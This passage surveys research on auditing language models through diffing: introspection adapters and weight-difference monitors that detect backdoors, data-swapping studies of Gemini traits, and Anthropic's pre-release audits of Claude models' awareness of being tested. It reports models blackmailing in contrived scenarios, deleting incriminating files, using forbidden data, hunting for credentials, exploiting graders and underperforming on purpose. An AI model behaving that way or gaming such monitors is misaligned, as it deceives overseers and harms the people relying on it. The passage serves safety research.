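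In the main experiment, each of 4,760 changes gave a model a favourite topic, such as basketball, which it brought up only if the prompt began with a particular code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the changes and tested it on the other 100. Qwen3-4B with the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming the topic without using the codes. Asking the changed models directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

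The adapter worked only on the kind of change it was trained on. When the researchers applied it to models trained on news stories, it scored 1.25 at recovering the headline, barely better than asking the models without the adapter. A version trained to report the trigger codes got none right in 500 attempts. Goel and colleagues suggest that a hidden behaviour may be much easier to find than its trigger. A reviewer might therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour but not when to expect it.

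In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and about 600 training models with more varied behaviours. On the AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that reads a model's internals reached 44%.

They also tested a model much like the one Kocher and colleagues examined, with 52 habits meant to get high scores from AI reward models. Questioning the model with the adapter brought out 16 of the habits, compared with two without it. The model's answers never mentioned the goal behind the habits. An auditor could find many of a model's new habits this way without learning what goal they serve.

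Another of their experiments, which bears on relative and absolute claims, tested two harmful behaviours. The model reported having the behaviour in 22% and 26% of responses when fine-tuning had added it to the model that the adapter was built for, but in only 8% and 10% when that starting model already had it. Two behaviours are limited evidence, but the result suggests that the method is better at revealing what fine-tuning added than what was there before.

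False reports are common. In a test on two models that deliberately underperformed, 33% of responses with the adapter mentioned something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that had other problems. A reviewer would need to compare rates across models instead of trusting a single answer. The method also requires the weights, and training the adapter requires fine-tuning hundreds of versions of the starting model. All these adapters learn from behaviours that researchers planted and could therefore describe. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to extend the approach to changes that nobody planted.

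### Finding the main directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do without labelled examples. They subtract each weight matrix in the original model from the matching one in the fine-tuned model, and use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to write the difference as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + σ₃**u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

Each term takes the part of the matrix's input that lies along one direction, **v**, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, **u**, to the output. The σ's are the strengths of the terms, in descending order. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model processes ordinary text, they record how closely its activations align with each direction, and flag any text whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

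The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more text. If all the texts are of the same general kind, the newest of n texts has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million texts the rate should be no more than about 0.26%.

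In eight of nine tests on backdoored models, the monitor flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts with the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the remaining test it flagged two-thirds, probably because triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary text and had widened the normal range. For three models that had undergone unlearning, it flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about the subjects they were meant to forget. Steering with the directions restored 77% of one model's original performance on questions about dangerous biology, which is further evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it.

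A monitor can catch a backdoor the first time someone uses it, but finding it before release is harder. An auditor can get the directions from the weights without any text, but has to read texts that align with a direction to learn what it does. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three public chat models using a million conversations. For example, they found that many directions in Qwen 2.5 7B related to emoji, and in a test of 50 suitable prompts, the model used emoji in half its answers, compared with 26% for an Olmo model and 6% for a Llama model. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they could not have found a backdoor this way if none of the conversations had contained its trigger.

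Many LoRA fine-tunes change each matrix along fewer than 20 directions, so keeping 20 captures the whole change to the matrices the method examines. Full post-training can change a matrix along thousands of directions, and the method still keeps only 20. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the strongest direction of each weight difference, and concludes that the changes in behaviour are concentrated there. But a weak, harmful side effect of ordinary post-training might well lie among the directions that both methods discard.

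If comparing weights shows a difference of exactly zero for a layer, this proves that training did not change that layer. A developer who fine-tunes only a few layers can therefore rule out changes to the others without any tests, although the altered layers may use the unchanged ones in new ways.

### Which stage of training made the difference?

A developer with the training data and intermediate snapshots can also trace where a change came from. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, before any reinforcement learning. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team applied SFT alone to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared the resulting models with the released ones.

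The two sets of models behaved very similarly, both in their scores on ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks and in their rates of unwanted behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT. This surprised them, and it goes against the expectation that reinforcement learning is the stage to worry about.

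The team rightly warns against generalising from this. OpenAI's goblins, for example, came from a reward in reinforcement learning. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, and another comment was that the tests might have missed the properties that reinforcement learning affects. The comparison supports the relative claim that later training changed little *on these tests*. It can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, since every model tested had both.

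### Swapping parts of two training pipelines

To find out which part of SFT causes a trait, the same team mixed the training of Gemini 3 Flash with that of Olmo 3. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) examines three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

- It expresses negative emotion when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong.
- It doubts that the year is really 2026.
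- It resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the responses. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model showed the blackmail and the confusion about dates. Both traits largely disappeared when the responses came from Olmo's original data, which other models had generated. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same, the responses must have made the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and hardly depended on which model the responses came from.

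The team then looked for the responses that produced each trait. Dates came up in the responses to 734 of the 10,000 prompts. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause the confusion about dates, and using Olmo's for these and Gemini's for the rest removed it. Swapping the responses to the 540 prompts that led to role-play had the same effect on blackmail. But deleting either set of prompts hardly changed the corresponding trait.

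This suggests that filtering out examples of a behaviour may not prevent it. Deleting the 734 prompts leaves more than 9,000 other Gemini responses, which evidently show enough of the same tendency to produce the trait. Replacing the responses also gives the model 734 examples of handling dates without confusion. A researcher who only deletes data could therefore conclude that the original examples had no influence, even though they can produce the trait by themselves.

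Google DeepMind considers seven explanations but doesn't settle on any of them. One is that the remaining responses contain mild versions of the trait that a filter can't recognise. Another is that the model infers from the rest of the data what kind of assistant it is supposed to be and adopts the matching traits. The results count against "subliminal learning", in which traits pass between models through unrelated data. That effect is thought to require models that started from the same weights, and these models started from different ones.

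*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* describes similar failures in Olmo 3. Many general behaviours appeared even after training on only a narrow slice of the data, such as the programming examples. The paper's leading hypothesis is that SFT shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that includes these behaviours, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning often reuses existing mechanisms. Refusal was the main exception and was much easier to filter out.

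Removing every example of a behaviour from the training data is therefore weak evidence that training did not add the behaviour. Swapping gives better evidence about causes, but each swap requires another training run. Someone also has to know about the trait and guess which prompts matter, so swapping is a way to explain a difference that a developer has already found.

### Predicting changes from preference data

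Some training data can show how a model might change before it is trained. A preference dataset pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. If the better responses also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model may learn to write longer or more flattering responses.

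Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about the ideal outcome of such training. If r is the reward that the preferences imply for a response, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, then

p_new = p_old × exp(r / β) × constant.

The difference between the new and old models' log-probabilities is the reward divided by β, plus a constant. Logit diff amplification magnifies this same difference. In the ideal case, amplifying whole responses with α = 1 has the same effect as doubling the reward, so an amplified model gives an idea of what stronger training would have produced.

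Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of contributions from many concepts, some of them unintended. To find these concepts, they ran a sparse autoencoder on the responses in Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs, and looked for groups of features that were more active on the preferred responses. Because longer responses activate more features, the researchers compared each cluster of similar pairs with the rest of the dataset to cancel out such general effects. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and measured what changed.

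The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. Predictions of changes for particular kinds of prompts explained 58%. These kinds of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to have a noticeable effect.

The 90% figure is impressive, but it doesn't measure recall. The researchers used the same autoencoder to make the predictions and to measure the outcome, so a change that its features can't represent would be missing from both. They also measured the changes on prompts from the training data, not on unrelated ones.

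Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) lists several changes the method found that few people would have tested for. After DPO, the model was more willing to help with harmful requests framed as fiction. It gave more links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. It praised users for nonsensical theories of physics, although general tests showed no clear rise in flattery. It also enthusiastically wrote stories about people whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, because such stories were ranked above polite refusals in the dataset.

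To check the method against a known answer, the team rewrote 5% of the data so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses to one set of test prompts. The method identified the problem, and the team could largely prevent it in several ways, such as subtracting a "goblin score" from the reward or adding a request for goblins to the training prompts so that the model would not learn to mention them by default. Real problems were harder to fix. Goodfire reports that it could restore the lost refusals while keeping most of the gains in ability, but only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.

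Filtering works fairly well for lost refusals. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* used a simple classifier on a model's activations to find the preference pairs that had taught Olmo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests. Retraining without these pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, while retraining with the better and worse responses swapped reduced it by 78%. As in the Gemini experiments, correcting bad examples worked better than removing them, but the gap was much smaller.

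This work needs far more access than a comparison of answers. Ai2 explains that Goodfire relied on individual preference pairs, intermediate snapshots, training recipes and a standard set of tests, all of which Ai2 publishes. Few companies publish these materials, and an outside auditor of a commercial model would depend on the developer for all of them. With these materials, a developer can make a stronger causal claim than a diff of the finished models allows. For example, it could show that certain preference pairs weakened the model's refusals and that retraining without those pairs reversed most of the loss. To claim that the rest of the data taught nothing harmful, the developer would still need to know how many harmful lessons the method misses. So far, the tests with a known answer cover only a handful of planted traits.

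## Diffing in the assessment of models before release

In September 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used diffing to look for changes that its ordinary tests might have missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, describes this as the first audit of a leading model's internals before release, as far as the company knew.

### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

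The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, and used its features to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. They checked that the autoencoder also fitted other snapshots by confirming that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable.

They then compared the two snapshots on eight sets of text. Four tested for misbehaviour. Three of those offered chances for blackmail, research sabotage or financial crime, and the fourth consisted of synthetic scenarios that tempted the model to do something harmful. Two other sets covered opinions and sycophancy. The last two, pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, served mainly as controls. For each set, the researchers averaged every feature's strength over all tokens and listed the features that had risen or fallen most.

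A feature for "fake or suspicious content" was among the ten features that rose most on each of the four misbehaviour tests, and ranked first on two. Features for fictional things, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose on some of the tests. Post-training apparently made the model represent the test scenarios more strongly as artificial.

The synthetic scenarios provide the best evidence for this, because the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone. On the other three tests, they included the model's responses, so the features could simply have reflected the model's remarks about being tested.

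Some of the other changes looked reassuring. On the misbehaviour tests, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs became less active. On the sycophancy test, features for factual explanation became more active, which fits other evidence that the model flattered users less.

Hardly anything changed on pretraining text, and the changes on ordinary chat mostly concerned the format of a conversation. A reviewer who had used only those texts would have missed the change in how the model represented tests. The lists for the misbehaviour tests also contained many irrelevant features. For example, the ten that rose most on research sabotage included features for C# code, colons in structured data and measurements in brackets.

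The researchers also used logit diff amplification to compare Sonnet 4.5 with the earlier snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. On the synthetic scenarios, amplification made the model say more often, and earlier in its response, that it was being tested. In one scenario, the model could alter or delete files in its own interest. Sonnet 4.5 began to analyse the scenario without mentioning a test, while the amplified version said the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it.

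Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual mistake with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic took this as a sign that too much training against sycophancy could make a model rude.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Sonnet 4.5 rarely did anything harmful when it said it was being tested. If it behaved well partly because it recognised tests, the tests would underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the researchers could not solve the problem by discarding the responses that mentioned being tested.

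They instead chose 14 directions that seemed related to tests or artificial situations. Four were the features the diff had picked out, and six were other features of the same kind. They made the remaining four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. For example, they subtracted the activations for a prompt announcing a real scenario from those for a prompt announcing a fictional one. They then suppressed one direction at a time by steering against it at every token.

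| Test | Responses that mention a test | Harmful actions | Harmful actions with one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The rate of harmful actions stayed at zero or rose to 1–5% for most directions, and reached 8–9% for the worst. When the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength, the model mentioned tests slightly less often and took no harmful actions. This control makes it unlikely that general damage from steering explains the result.

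The researchers also suppressed some of the directions during 50 longer audits, in which another AI model invents a situation and plays everyone else in it. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 had access to user data labelled "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Suppression mainly made the model go along with harmful instructions or with where the story was heading, and did not lead it to pursue harmful aims of its own.

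Steering shows how a direction can change the model's behavior, but not how much the direction affects behavior without steering. To measure that, the team took 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot. Among those that didn't mention a test, the strength of the four features only weakly predicted which were harmful. The features therefore explain a small part of why the model behaved well in some cases and badly in others.

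### How much of the improvement was real?

Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the synthetic scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in none. This supports the claim that the new model behaves better than the old one only if the test measures both models equally well. The diff gave a reason to doubt this by suggesting that Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to recognise tests, which could lower its rate of harmful actions in them even if it behaves no better elsewhere.

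The worst result under suppression, 8–9%, would cancel about three-quarters or more of the improvement. This is not a good estimate of how much of the improvement came from recognising tests, for several reasons:

- The researchers tried 14 directions, and this was the most harmful result.
- Suppression may have left some awareness of being tested, in which case the true effect could be larger.
- A direction may also represent something else that affects behaviour.
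- Sonnet 4 had no directions suppressed, although Anthropic expects that other Claude models also react to signs of a test. Its rate might have risen too.

Even the remaining gap between 8–9% and 11% is too small to be meaningful with 100 scenarios.

Later findings have raised doubts about one of the directions, which contrasts an AI "undergoing testing" with one having a conversation. In the most striking example from the synthetic scenarios, suppressing this direction led the model to delete incriminating files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, cites work by Aranguri and Bloom which found that steering with the direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic's own experiments supported this. A friendlier model might be more willing to go along with a harmful scenario, whether or not it recognised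 a test.

There is also good evidence that some of the improvement was real. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 took harmful actions over 40% of the time, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any suppression. The same interventions had a larger effect on the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final model, and in some cases made the snapshot worse than Sonnet 4 on the synthetic scenarios. Later training must therefore have improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on these directions. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even in test situations that could easily arise in real use, where it had no way to know it was being tested.

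Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 improved on some tests partly because it was aware of being tested. Anthropic also doubted that post-training had created the ability to recognise tests. When AISI directly asked the model to identify tests, it was not especially good at this compared with earlier models. Post-training may instead have made an existing ability more prominent, as training did with GPT-4o's toxic persona.

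### What later Claude models' assessments kept

The diff of Sonnet 4.5 influenced how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, which it released two months later. Sonnet 4.5's training had included scenarios very similar to the synthetic ones in the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company removed such scenarios from Opus 4.5's training, along with other material that it suspected of teaching the model to look for tests.

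This worked only partly. AISI found that an early snapshot mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5, when neither model reasoned before answering. But the rate rose during training and ended close to Sonnet 4.5's. Suppressing test-related directions increased misbehaviour only slightly in a few settings, and random directions sometimes had effects of similar size. Anthropic judged that awareness of tests affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, although the two experiments differed too much for a direct comparison.

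Anthropic repeated the feature diff on Opus 4.5, but the results were harder to interpret. Features for storytelling rose on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. On the blackmail test, a feature for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions fell. That could mean training had weakened a safeguard, or that the model increasingly treated the scenario as a story with nothing to refuse. Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear.

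Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) compares the finished model's behaviour with its base model's. The researchers collected transcripts in which post-trained versions had done something wrong, cut each one off just before the harmful action, and had both models continue. Post-training increased cheating on tasks and "overeagerness", in which a model goes beyond what its user wanted, but made deception and destructive actions slightly less common.

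This experiment directly tests whether post-training made harmful behaviour more common, and for some kinds of behaviour it did. The choice of transcripts favours finding increases, because each came from a case where a post-trained model had misbehaved. However, the text before the cut may have nudged the base model towards misbehaviour, which would hide some of the increase.

The researchers had much less success finding the causes of these changes inside the model. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, and they found no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its strength had changed. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better in some cases, turning up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

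Even the direction of a change can be misleading. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to continue, because it more often identified the danger and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the idea no longer came up. A safety claim based on a harmful feature not having become stronger would therefore need evidence about what that feature does at different strengths.

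For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic compared snapshots with another tool, a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into short, plain descriptions. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each of many coding transcripts and looked for descriptions of someone grading the work. This "grader awareness" increased during training in the coding tasks where the model had more opportunity to exploit its grader, and the model seldom expressed it in its text. In the worrying cases, the model seemed to be choosing actions to please the grader.

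These descriptions can be wrong, so the team checked them against directions obtained from contrasting prompts, and the two broadly agreed. Steering against grader awareness reduced habits such as advertising good conduct and announcing that the model was following instructions. It also lowered the model's reward, but did not seriously increase misbehaviour. Anthropic warns that the version it studied differed from the final Mythos 5 in important ways, so the final model may have developed differently.

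The researchers also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and couldn't find it. They suspect that the dictionaries lacked the right features or that their method of interpreting features was inadequate. The feature-based search apparently missed a safety-relevant change that arose in a real model and wasn't planted.

By 2026, Anthropic's methods had changed. It still compared snapshots and suppressed test-related directions, but its analyses of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 no longer centred on ranking every feature by how much it had changed. For routine monitoring during training, the researchers mostly chose concerns in advance, such as deception, cheating and awareness of tests, and searched for signs of them. This probably produces fewer irrelevant results, but it gives up some of diffing's original appeal, the chance to find a problem nobody had thought of.

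The difficulty that the Sonnet 4.5 diff exposed also persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on several measures of misbehaviour, but that references to being tested appeared significantly more often in its outputs than in those of earlier models. So far, the company has seen only modest effects of this awareness on behaviour.

### Arguing from an earlier model

Developers often make relative safety claims without a diff. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes that model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor. Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5 describes the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 system card adds that the model did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Both comparisons can be accurate, but a reader who sees only one will get a different impression depending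 on which one it is.

Anthropic also used comparison to help decide which safeguards Sonnet 4.5 needed against misuse for biological and other weapons. It had already applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and it gave Sonnet 4.5 the same protections because the model outperformed Opus 4.1 on many tests. Anthropic could not rule out that these models were dangerous enough to require the protections, but it had not established that any of them was.

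This argument is cautious because the comparison sets a minimum level of protection. A model at least as capable as its predecessor should have at least the same safeguards. The comparison can't show that those safeguards are enough, since a more capable model may need stronger ones. Anthropic therefore used separate tests to check whether Sonnet 4.5 needed the next level, ASL-4.

If a strong model cannot automate AI research to a dangerous extent, a weaker one presumably can't either. Anthropic relied on this reasoning for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were less capable than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so the company had to assess it directly. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on the rate of progress, because recent models had exceeded the human thresholds on all but one of its automated research tasks.

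Comparative arguments about a model's motives are weaker. Anthropic had published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work, and believed the report would meet the company's standard for more capable models. It did not do a full analysis for Opus 4.5, but argued that it could make at least as strong a case because Opus 4.5 had misbehaved less in a preliminary audit and the company had since added safeguards. The first reason depends on the kind of behavioural comparison that the Sonnet 4.5 diff had called into question.

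Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports on its models. Under its current policy, when it releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis in the last report. For Mythos Preview, it concluded that the risk from misaligned behaviour was very low but higher than for earlier models. It later concluded that Mythos 5 did not raise this risk significantly further, partly because the two models had similar capabilities and results on alignment tests.

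But people would use the model differently. Mythos Preview was available only to selected partners, while Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 and extra safeguards, was open to the public. Anthropic therefore considered two additional risks, that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in governments, and compared it with Opus 4.8, which was already in general use. Mythos Preview had few users and Opus 4.8 was less capable, so neither predecessor fully matched the new situation. The hip implant that combined parts from different approved devices had a similar gap in its evidence. Fable 5's safeguards narrow the gap by passing some risky requests to Opus 4.8.

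Outside reviewers also compare new models with earlier ones. Before the release of Mythos 5, the independent evaluator METR tested it on 38 difficult software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, but METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. Using background information about earlier models and trends, METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the expected rate of progress. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be more confident.

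Frequent releases encourage such comparisons. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* focuses on what has changed because system cards now appear so often.

### Claims that training added nothing harmful

In these assessments, Anthropic never uses a diff to claim that post-training added nothing harmful. It came closest with Sonnet 4.5, when it reported that none of the features that changed during training were related to deception or secrecy. But it immediately added that the experiments were "far from airtight" and could not conclusively rule out strategic deception.

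That caution was justified. The diff covered only one layer and eight sets of text, and averaging over all the tokens could have hidden a brief change. Sparse autoencoders also later failed to find grader awareness in Mythos 5.

OpenAI diffed misaligned versions of GPT-4o for a different purpose, to explain misbehaviour it had deliberately caused. Google DeepMind came closer to such a claim when it found that training after SFT had changed little in Gemini, but it based that finding on a chosen set of behavioural tests rather than a search of the models' internals.
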